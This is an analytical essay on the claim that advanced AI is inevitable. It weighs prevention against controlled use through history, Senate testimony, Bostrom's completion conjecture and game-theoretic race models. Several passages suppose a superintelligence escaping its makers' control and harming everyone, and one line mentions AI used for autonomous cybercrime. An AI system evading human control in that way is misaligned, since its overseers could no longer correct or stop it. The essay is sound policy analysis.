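# "If it can be developed, it will be developed": the inevitability argument and the choice between preventing advanced AI and controlling its use

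## The argument and the terms it uses

People who make the inevitability argument believe that somebody will build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) whatever any one government or company decides. They conclude that policy should govern how people use the technology, or settle who gets it first, instead of trying to stop it. Advanced AI means today's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and their successors, up to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. One reason to try to stop it is the risk of human extinction. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the heads of the other top AI companies all regard extinction caused by AI as a real possibility.

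The dispute is between two kinds of policy, prevention and controlled use. Prevention stops anyone from creating a technology, or a dangerous class of it. Controlled use lets people create the technology but limits who may use it, for what, and under which safeguards. Governments commonly do both. Many ban human cloning, and nearly all let companies build cars but license the drivers. If the inevitability argument is sound, only controlled use makes sense for AI, unless a government prefers to race to develop it first.

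### The five steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI can be developed.
2. If a technology can be developed, it will be developed.
3. So prevention will fail.
4. Failed prevention is worse than none.
5. So policy should control the use of advanced AI, or make sure that the right actor builds it first.

Step 2, the inevitability premise, gets nearly all the attention. Together with step 1 it implies step 3, but it doesn't specify a date. "It will be developed" is true whether somebody builds superintelligence in 2030 or 2130. A ban that held for a century would therefore count as a failure under step 3, although most people who want a ban would be very happy with that result.

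The bigger gap lies between steps 3 and 5. A policy can fall well short of its aim and still be worth having. Laws against counterfeiting, for example, are useful even though they have never ended it. Getting from "prevention will fail" to "do not try it" requires step 4, the claim that trying leaves the world worse off than not trying. There are serious reasons to believe this. Careful developers might obey a ban while careless ones ignored it, and the work might move into secret laboratories where regulators see less of it. A lost fight over a ban could also use up the political goodwill that ordinary safeguards needed. But a partly effective ban may give safety research more years, reduce the number of groups able to build the technology, and leave behind inspectors whom any scheme of controlled use would need. Which of these effects is larger is an empirical question that step 2 does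 not answer. Someone can therefore accept the inevitability premise and still favour prevention for the sake of delay, or reject the premise and still oppose prevention because it would require too much policing.

Step 5 offers two different policies, and each needs its own support. Racing makes sense only if the first builder can keep the lead, or do something useful with it before others catch up. Controlled use needs an explanation of why the pressures that defeat a ban on building would not also defeat controls on use. A company that builds a system because its rival is building one will be tempted to sell it for the same reason. Supporters of controlled use can reply that the law can control use more easily than building, because use involves customers, contracts and injured people who can sue. That is a fair answer for products sold openly, but a much weaker one for a military programme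 or a stolen copy.

The inevitability premise denies that restraint is possible. Restraint is a decision not to develop, or not to use, a technology that an actor could pursue and has reason to want, so declining to build a useless technology does not count. Restraint is coordinated when several actors each accept it on the condition that the others do too.

### Where development ends and use begins

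Steps 2 and 3 are about development and step 5 is mostly about use, so the argument depends on a boundary between them. A car crosses that boundary when it leaves the factory. The boundary is less obvious for an AI model, as the stages of its life cycle show.

Development starts with research, in which engineers look for better designs and methods and test them on small models. The next stage is training, the computation that creates a model from data. The developer starts with a very large set of more or less random numbers and feeds in text, images and other material. After each batch, a program adjusts the numbers slightly so that the model's predictions fit the data better. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The final numbers, called weights,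 make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it.

Running a trained model is called inference. The computer applies the finished weights to a request and produces an answer, at a tiny fraction of what training cost. Inference begins well before the public hears of a model. The developer's staff run it to find out what it can do, and then often put it to work inside the company, for instance writing the software for its successor. (Testing shades into use here, and no sharp line divides them.)

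A developer can release a model in one of two ways. It can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows it to monitor the requests, refuse some of them and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model "open-weight", but it cannot then recall the copies.

Development is research and training, until the model's weights exist. Use is every run of the model after that, inside or outside the company. A law that covers only products on the market therefore excludes a good deal of use.

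The boundary matters more because AI is a dual-use technology, one that serves both peaceful and harmful, often military, ends. Uranium enrichment is the usual example, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, the weights of a general-purpose model that help a chemist look for a medicine can help someone else look for a poison, and no developer knows how to train in the first ability while reliably leaving out the second. Supporters of controlled use conclude that the law should separate good uses from bad ones, as it does with chemicals. Supporters of prevention respond that the dangerous ability already exists when training ends, before any rule about use can take effect. They therefore want to restrict training, which requires chips and electricity that are hard to hide. One tool they propose is a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of computation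 that may be used to train a model. An agreement between states to set such a limit would also need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply.

### How the saying came down to Silicon Valley

The idea behind step 2 is older than the AI industry, and several of the people who expressed it memorably were worried by it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, told a US government security hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He was explaining how resistance to the hydrogen bomb had faded once a clever design was found. The temptation he described was strong only when the physics was elegant, and in 1949, when the available design was poor, he had himself advised against a crash programme to build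 the bomb.

Writers usually attribute a blunter rule, that what can be made will be made, to Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, though their wording varies. Gabor was hardly resigned to it. The encyclopedia entry *Dennis Gabor* lists among his popular books *Proper Priorities of Science and Technology* (1972), a title that suggests he thought people could set priorities.

Hasan Ozbekhan, a systems scientist and planner, warned of a different danger in his 1967 essay *The triumph of technology: "can" implies "ought"*. The title reverses an old principle of moral philosophy, that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan argued that industrial societies had come to treat the mere feasibility of a project as a reason for carrying it out. He proposed planning that sets goals first and then assesses feasibility in light of them.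 Gabor's rule is a prediction, while Ozbekhan was criticising a value judgement. In practice people move from one to the other, because asking whether a technology should be developed starts to seem pointless once they believe it will be.

Ida Hoos (1968) made that last point a year later in *Technology and Morals*, a working paper for a NASA-funded project at Berkeley. She considered how historians such as Oswald Spengler and Arnold Toynbee would have answered the question of whether people can control technology. She thought they would probably have called its consequences inevitable, a position that "would foreclose further discussion". She preferred to treat control as a matter of trade-offs between present and future benefits and costs, and doubted whether her contemporaries were willing to give up many of the benefits. That explanation is more uncomfortable than fate because it leaves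 people responsible. Langdon Winner (1977) later devoted a book, *Autonomous Technology*, to the idea of technology out of control and its history in political thought.

The computer scientist Bill Joy drew the opposite conclusion from similar fears. In his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he considered several technologies of the coming century, including AI, and judged that no defence against them would work. The only realistic course he saw was relinquishment: "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". He found the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons encouraging. Joy arrives at prevention by ruling out defence after the fact, while the inevitability argument rules out prevention and leaves control or a race. Both are arguments by elimination, so each is only as strong as its case against the option it rules out.

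In 2019, Altman told the *New York Times*, "Technology happens because it is possible," which Obsolete describes as a conscious paraphrase of Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer spoke of people who see an attractive problem and go ahead, but Altman's sentence leaves out the people. The manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement in favour of faster technological progress, goes further. It derives the coming of human-level AI from the second law of thermodynamics and declares that "this engine cannot be stopped". The start-up Mechanize has defended the premise in an essay, with more practical reasons. Obsolete reports that the usual argument inside the AI companies is more modest, that if we do not build it, someone less responsible will. This is a claim about competitors and does not depend on a law of history.

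### The premise in the US Senate

Legislators have also taken up the idea. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, coded their testimony statement by statement, and grouped the coded passages into themes. She found that industry witnesses repeatedly put forward three beliefs, which senators adopted: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead in it for the sake of American values.

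Leach did the coding alone and gives examples of each theme without counting them, so her study shows that senators and witnesses talked this way, but not how often or how many of them disagreed. She is also an open critic of the industry. She says ten of the sixteen participants represented it, but her own list has 21 names, which would put the industry's share slightly under half.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the algorithms and send the software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. It accurately describes published research and open-weight models. But a model that nobody has trained yet has no weights to send, and the next frontier model still needs a vast number of chips of the kind NVIDIA sells. The genie metaphor combines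 two claims, that existing AI cannot be recalled and that future AI cannot be prevented, and Dally's evidence supports only the first.

Both branches of step 5 appear in the testimony too. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on the deployment of AI in specific cases, "not regulating the technology itself", which is a pure case of controlled use. Dally wanted Congress to weigh security and abuse against keeping the US lead. Leach notices a tension between the industry's claim that AI is unstoppable and its warning that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. Both claims can be true if regulation would stall AI in America while development continued elsewhere. But then the argument depends on what foreign competitors would do, and a witness who says only that the technology is inevitable has not made that argument.

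At the subcommittee's second hearing, its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that some experts wanted to pause AI development, but "I don't think it's going to happen". His reason was that the country was in a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the witnesses that day, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter asking for such a pause. Yet Russell also gave one of the better reasons to expect that a pause would be hard to achieve. He estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

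Leach reads Blumenthal's remark as an example of the inevitability argument, but goes too far in concluding that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider rules to slow development or limit the companies' power. Altman had asked the same subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models, and Blumenthal proposed a licensing scheme later in 2023. Blumenthal did rule out a pause, on the grounds that AI development was a gold rush without law enforcers. Legislators can change that, so his forecast was partly about what he and his colleagues would choose to do.

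## Whether every possible technology gets made

The claim that "if it can be developed, it will be developed" can mean different things, depending on when the technology will arrive, who will build it, what has to happen first, and how precisely the prediction describes it. The argument against prevention rests on a strong version of the claim, but most of the evidence supports mild ones.

### Versions of the premise

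The clearest difference is timing, because step 2 doesn't specify a date. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun as steam escaped from it. Useful steam power came more than 1,600 years later, when Thomas Newcomen's engine began pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712.

The premise also leaves open how many people will build the technology, since one laboratory is enough to make it true. Nearly seventy years after the first satellite, for example, only about a dozen countries have launched one on their own rocket. The number of builders matters a great deal for a technology that becomes dangerous only when many people own it, but little if a single superintelligent system could do irreparable harm.

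Some people who call a technology inevitable mean that it will come whatever anyone does, while others mean only that it will come if research continues. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a similar split among technological determinists. In the strong form, technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. In the weaker form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum matters more. A ban is hopeless if the strong form is true. If only the weaker form is true, a ban's chances depend on how much stronger technical momentum is than society's influence.

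Finally, the prediction may be about a broad capability, such as "Machines will do most office work", or about one design, such as "Companies will build autonomous systems that pursue long-term goals without supervision". Evidence for the first prediction does not by itself support the second.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful statement of the premise in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture says that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". A technology is possible, in this sense, if it is consistent with the laws of physics and the limits of available materials.

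Bostrom gives a reason to believe that every possible technology will eventually be made. Funding one line of research instead of another brings some capabilities sooner, but the neglected ones still arrive later. Either researchers reach them by a roundabout route, or better instruments and general understanding make the direct route so easy that it takes little effort. Genome sequencing is an example of the second process. An international consortium needed more than a decade to sequence the first human genome, but a single laboratory can now sequence one in about a day.

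The EA Forum entry *Technological completion conjecture* extends the hypothesis to "all technological capabilities" that physics allows. This omits Bostrom's words "important basic" and so includes even trivial gadgets. Bostrom is talking about broad capabilities that people could get through *some* technology, whatever its design. He also notes that people who obtain a capability may never use it. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička discusses, makes a related point when he says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. But someone must first decide to develop the technology.

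A collapse of civilisation or a worldwide end to research would violate the condition, but a ban on one technology would not, as long as the rest of science went on. So if the conjecture is true, and superintelligence is possible and counts as an important basic capability, a ban on superintelligence would eventually fail. Supporters of a permanent ban cannot rely on the condition and have to hold that the conjecture has exceptions.

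Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so hard to reach that even endless effort would not achieve it. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research continued, as would happen under a permanent and successful ban. He adds that one can find the general idea plausible without thinking it strictly true, and then look for the exceptions.

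He is also flexible about when and how technologies arrive. He writes that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time and place, or a slow trickle of inventions might replace it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about AI's long-term future, Fisher and Severini (2025) contrast this caution with the confidence of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983, Vinge declared that a technological "singularity", a point beyond which machine intelligence transforms human life, was bound to come. He thought we could be surer of that outcome than of the process leading to it.

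### How long "eventually" can last

A little arithmetic shows how much room the word "eventually" leaves. Let h be the chance that somebody develops the technology in a given year, if nobody has done so before. Suppose for now that h is the same every year. The chance that nobody develops it in the first year is 1 − h, and the chance that nobody does so for T years running is (1 − h)^T. The chance that somebody has developed it by year T is therefore

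1 − (1 − h)^T

The table applies the formula to three values of h, chosen for illustration.

| Yearly chance (h) | By year 10 | By year 30 | By year 100 | Chance reaches half after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 18% | about 346 years |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% | about 34 years |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | about 3 years |

In every row the chance approaches 100% given enough time, so all three technologies are "inevitable eventually". But at 2% a year, a 30-year-old has an even chance of reaching 64 before anyone builds the technology, while at 20% a year she would probably see it by 34.

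Policy acts on h. Suppose that h would be 20% without a ban and 2% under a ban that some people evade. The ban lasts twenty years and then collapses completely. On the day it collapses, the chance that nobody has built the technology is 67%, compared with about 1% if there had been no ban. By the standard of step 3 this policy failed. (There is a catch. Chips and general knowledge may have kept improving in the meantime, in which case h after the collapse would be higher than it was before the ban. What the delay was worth depends on what people did with it.)

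Treating h as constant is a simplification. If Bostrom is right that neglected technologies get easier to develop, h rises over time. If it starts at 2% and doubles every decade, the chance of development passes half after 21 years, instead of 34 at a constant 2%. If it starts at 2% and halves every decade, the total chance never gets above about 33%. The total chance approaches 100% only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit, so a technology with some chance of being developed every year is not inevitable if that chance shrinks fast enough. It might shrink because a taboo hardens, expertise dies out or people find something better. Belief in a permanent ban depends on h falling, though there is a good argument that it will rise.

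Research might also get harder by itself. Fisher and Severini sketch three paths. If the bottlenecks that hold up innovations grow faster than the innovations do, each advance takes more work than the last and progress stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next one easier and progress accelerates. There is evidence for the first path in the wider economy. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, though more researchers and bigger budgets can make up for that.

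Progress in AI does not appear to be stagnating, however. In *On Inevitability*, a blog post against building superintelligence, Borretti (2026) says that AI went in five years from systems that could barely form a sentence to autonomous cybercrime. Technical difficulty is therefore a poor reason to expect a low h for advanced AI, and h will be low only if people make it low.

### The case that choices hardly matter

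Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the fullest recent defence of a strong version in *The future of AI is already written*. They wrote it for Mechanize, the start-up that wants to automate all human work, and end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way, and argue that humanity "will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". They say each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses, and that nobody designed these dependencies.

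Much of their evidence consists of simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. In the late 1930s Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran jet engines about a month apart.

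Sociologists have collected such cases for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901, according to Kelly's *Convergence* (2010). Robert Merton's *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) treated parallel discovery as the normal case and discoveries made by only one person as the exceptions that need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for instance, left discoveries that nobody knew of after his death, and others made them again, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts from Merton's paper. If two strangers reach the same result in the same year, the world would have had it even if one of them had not found it, which is a strong argument against the idea that progress depends on a few geniuses.

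Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, the number zero and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society facing it will find.

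They then consider two technologies that people seem to have rejected, nuclear power and human cloning. Nuclear power, they argue, was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. They say a fair test needs a technology without a substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which several states built despite efforts to stop them. Human cloning looks to them like a real counterexample, but they think the restraint so far proves little, because cloning's benefits would take decades or centuries to appear and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

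After these replies, the premise is narrower than step 2. Barnett and colleagues defend only the claim that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They think AI fits that description because it could raise productivity in almost every field, and a nation that did without it would soon fall far behind.

### What a list of inventions leaves out

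The lists contain only successes. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they prove several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because nobody who compiled them surveyed all ideas. They are even weaker evidence for the inevitability premise, because they cannot include a technology that nobody ever built. Suppose a thousand inventions were possible and people made six hundred of them, each one twice. Merton would be right about all six hundred, but the premise would still be false because four hundred were never made. To test the premise, we would need a count of the possible technologies that people never made, and no such count exists.

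According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also counted discoveries made by only one person as multiples, on the grounds that others would have made them if someone hadn't done so first. He took scientists' worry about being first as a sign that they expected this. His view is quite plausible for Darwin, since Alfred Russel Wallace was close behind him. As a general rule it is too convenient, because a discovery then supports the theory whether one person made it or two.

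Merton later wrote, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The accumulation is hard to undo, but attention depends on money, prestige and law. It may also depend on the fear of losing a race, although Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, calls the historical support for that motive "far from uniform". Vested interests are also among the things that hold change back, according to a summary of Ogburn (1923) in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*.

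Research on multiple discovery supports the claim that when many capable people are working on a problem, no single one of them is indispensable. This is a good reason to think that one company's withdrawal from AI would change little, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if governments stopped most capable people from working on AI at all.

Similarly, the three older failures that Barnett and colleagues cite are mostly failures of controlled use. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the software spread over the internet. In all three cases the technology already existed, and a government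 was trying to limit who had it or what they did with it, although the British law was also partly preventive, since it aimed to keep foreigners from building their own machines. These cases don't weaken the argument for hastening automation, but they are awkward evidence for controlled use.

### Order, dates and designs

A technology's dependence on earlier ones limits how soon people can build it, but not how late. In 1519 nobody in the Americas smelted iron, though smiths in the Near East had done so for more than 2,500 years. If societies do converge on the same technologies, some can still lag others by thousands of years.

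Barnett and colleagues give a more modern example of speed. From NVIDIA's revenue they infer that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later. The field was well funded, and no government was trying to prevent anyone from training such a model. The example is therefore evidence that h is high without a ban, but it doesn't show what h would be under one.

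Convergence is also easier to find when one describes things coarsely. The three authors note that vertebrates and cephalopods evolved similar camera-like eyes, but insects see well enough for their purposes with compound eyes. They also list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations share. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, but archaeologists have found no sign that they built carts, the wheel's most important use, perhaps because they had no animals to pull them.

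Described broadly, AI is "machines that do valuable mental work", and few supporters of prevention want to ban that whole category. They object to particular designs. The essay *Keep the Future Human* calls the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate" and argues that we can build excellent AI tools without "a successor species".

Barnett and colleagues answer this with the best part of their case on design, a comparison of two ways to clean rooms. A worker with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in each room, while a thousand robots that work alone can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The same reasoning applies to nearly every job, so in the long run autonomous systems should beat tools that assist people. This is a good reason to expect buyers to want autonomy. But strong demand for something dangerous is the usual reason for prohibiting it, and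 how well a prohibition would hold is a separate question.

The answer also assumes that the owner keeps control of the machine. Borretti denies this for superintelligence. He accepts that it would make the economy grow explosively, but thinks humans would probably have no share in the growth because they would have lost control. If he is right, superintelligence would give its adopters no lasting advantage. So the narrowed premise covers it only if developers can keep it under control. On this account, whether superintelligence is inevitable depends partly on whether it is safe and whether the people who might build it believe it is.

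### How many people could build it

Borretti also asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" By his account there are in effect two frontier AI companies, both in the same city, and each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. So few researchers can make those advances that the same people keep moving between companies. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons would have been easier to call inevitable when Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all wanted them.

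The chance that a technology gets made depends partly on how many groups are trying to build it. If ten groups each have an independent 2% chance of success every year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% a year. With two groups it is about 4%. Groups that share staff are not independent, however. The AI companies moved through the same methods in roughly the same years, but they hired from one another. This makes them a weaker example of Merton's multiple discoveries than Hall and Héroult, who shared no staff and did not know of each other's work.

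Two companies is too low a count, though, since Borretti himself puts China in the race alongside America, and Google also trains frontier models. His observation also describes present costs. As chips and methods improve, the same capability gets cheaper and more groups can afford it, which is the process behind the completion conjecture. Because few groups can afford to build advanced AI now, it is easier to prevent in the next few years than a cheap technology would be. This is weaker evidence that it could still be prevented in 2050, unless the limits on building it tighten as costs fall.

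Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, made a more general objection in the *Guardian* in 2025. He argued that technology is the product of deliberate human choices, and that people can shape the powerful forces that motivate those choices. Determinists can grant that people choose. They think that profit and fear make the choice easy to predict, just as it is easy to predict that nearly everybody will pick up money lying in the street, so the appeal to human choice is not enough to refute them. Lovely also claims that people have shaped those forces before, which is a real problem for determinists if the historical cases support it.

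### A prediction that no delay can refute

Those cases can count against the premise only if its defenders agree beforehand on what would count. Barnett and colleagues write that bans "will only delay the inevitable". On that view, a technology that nobody has built is only delayed, however much time passes. One generation may well be too short a test in the case of cloning, but they don't name a period that would be long enough.

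Borretti suggests adding a date by replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Somebody might then call human-level AI 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. Events could prove these claims wrong, and Borretti himself rejects both. Being 90% sure that somebody will build superintelligence within ten years requires a high h, about 21% a year if it is constant. Concluding that prevention is futile also requires h to stay about that high while governments are seriously trying to lower it.

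When a prediction has no date, he writes, people slide from claims about the distant future to conclusions about the present. Humans may well not be the dominant intelligence in the universe a million years from now, but that doesn't mean we should build their successors today, just as the fact that a person will die someday doesn't give them a reason to die today.

The record of long-range forecasts gives little reason to be confident about dates. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction as a model for all technological progress. In 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have also made poor forecasts. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who has spent much of his career fitting S-shaped curves to growth, expected internet use to level off at about 72%. It is now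 around 92% in the United States and still rising.

Fisher and Severini find no agreed method for deciding how much history a forecaster should use. Some writers extend trends that begin at the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu refuses to estimate the effects of AI more than ten years ahead. Fisher and Severini discuss whether AI will transform society rather than whether anyone will build it, but both questions raise the same difficulty. Borretti adds that the trends people cite for superintelligence would equally support other futures, such as one in which people upload their minds to computers. For policy, it is more useful to ask what will happen within ten years, because people can check the answer and their decisions can change it.

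Barnett and colleagues allow that delaying a transformative technology may be possible, and deny only that humanity can forgo it altogether. Their objection to delay instead weighs harms and benefits. They argue that automation would bring great wealth and medical cures for billions of people now alive, so waiting would do terrible harm.

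## Whether someone else will build it if we do not

AI companies usually argue that if they don't build advanced AI, someone less responsible will. That could be true even if people never build most possible technologies. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when having a rival is a good reason to build.

### When building is always the better move

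Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to build an advanced AI system without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, neither gains an advantage, both have spent resources on a race, and each gets 1. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
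| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. B faces the same choice, so both build and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

The competitive argument is correct in such a game. A state that stops by itself gets the worst payoff, and the technology arrives anyway. Promises don't help, since each state gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own. If sanctions reduced a builder's payoff by more than 1, holding back would be the better move whatever the other state did. Playing the game repeatedly can also help, because each side can punish the other's last move. But repetition doesn't help if the first builder wins for good, as people who favour a race to superintelligence expect.

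### What a shared catastrophe changes

Now suppose that the system might escape its makers' control and harm everybody. Let p be the chance that building, by one state or both, causes a catastrophe that leaves each player at −10. A lone builder gets 4 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, which is worth

4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p

The other payoffs change in the same way.

| | B holds back | B builds |
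|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −10p, 4 − 14p |
| **A builds** | 4 − 14p, −10p | 1 − 11p, 1 − 11p |

Once p is above 1/14, or about 7%, building alone is worth less than 3, so neither state wants to build while the other holds back. But if the other state is building, joining in is still better, because 1 − 11p is more than −10p whenever p is below 1. The danger already exists, and building gives the state a share of the benefits. The game therefore has two stable outcomes: both hold back or both build. Each state wants to do what it expects the other to do, and both prefer the outcome in which both hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

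Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be a game of this kind. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. But a system that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres before the system was finished. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could seize power at home. Barnett and colleagues argue that no ban could last because the advantage would be overwhelming, but Katzke and Futerman think the same advantage gives every state a reason to prefer that nobody builds the system.

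The 7% threshold comes from payoffs chosen for illustration. If the catastrophe left everyone at −100 instead of −10, the threshold would be about 1%. In the game, two projects are also no more dangerous than one. If each project carried an independent risk p, joining a race would add to the danger. A state would then do better to hold back, even while its rival built, if p were above 1/11, or about 9%.

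The least realistic assumption is that both states agree on p. Suppose A puts it at 2% and B at 20%. A values building alone at 3.72 and builds whatever B does. B expects this and builds too, because it values doing so at −1.2 and standing aside at −2. One optimistic state is therefore enough to start a race that the other thinks has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. Better evidence about the risk might change this outcome, but inspections wouldn't, because A isn't building out of fear that B will cheat.

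Katzke and Futerman limit their claim to superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its civilian and military uses are almost impossible to tell apart. Today's commercial competition may well be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that waits loses customers and each new product adds little danger. Yet the same companies are using the same chips to work towards superintelligence. States that wanted to stop before superintelligence would have to agree on where ordinary commercial competition ends and a race with different incentives begins.

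### How much trust restraint needs

In the assurance game, a state should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. Holding back is worth 3q − 10p(1 − q) to A, and building is worth (4 − 14p)q + (1 − 11p)(1 − q). Holding back is the better choice when

q > (1 − p) / 13p

The middle column of the table gives the result for three values of p. The last column repeats the calculation for a state that thinks defeat by its rival is as bad as the catastrophe, so standing aside while the rival builds is worth −10 instead of −10p.

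| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Confidence needed if losing the race is worth 0 | Confidence needed if losing the race is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 96% |
| 20% | 31% | 83% |
| 50% | 8% | 48% |

Katzke and Futerman say that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect, because the more a state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, the less confidence it needs in its rival. The middle column supports this. But they also assume that states see being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, and the last column shows that, at a 10% risk, a state with that fear would need to be almost certain that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race may also bring war, which makes building worth less than it is in this game. That is a fair point, but the result would then depend on another unknown number.

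They give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. Since 10% is less than 20%, it builds. This is probably the best version of the "someone else will" argument, because it works even if the rival is unlikely to succeed. But it treats the 20% as fixed. An agreement that brought China's chance below 10% would reverse the decision.

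So it matters a great deal whether one side can influence what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it can, through deterrence and cooperation, and that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. Visible restraint can also reassure a rival, provided the rival can verify it, and large data centres are at least easier to observe than intentions.

### More actors, more chances

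Agreement gets harder as the number of possible builders grows. If ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of building a dangerous system in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If one of the ten gives up, the chance that someone builds it falls only to 37%. If all ten agree to halve their own chance, it falls to 22%. Coordinated restraint therefore achieves much more in this example than restraint by one actor. But rivals who watch each other closely don't decide independently. If one withdraws, the others might slow down too, or they might decide that they can now win.

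None of the ten needs to be greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of what that is. Any one of them can go ahead without the others. If the project is in fact harmful, most will see that and hold back, but the most optimistic actor may not, and that actor effectively decides for everyone. The same formula applies, with each actor's chance of misjudging the project in place of the 5%.

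In one of their examples, the project's true value is −1, and the actors' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The actors are as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it, so the bias towards action comes entirely from the fact that any one of them can go ahead even if all the others decline.

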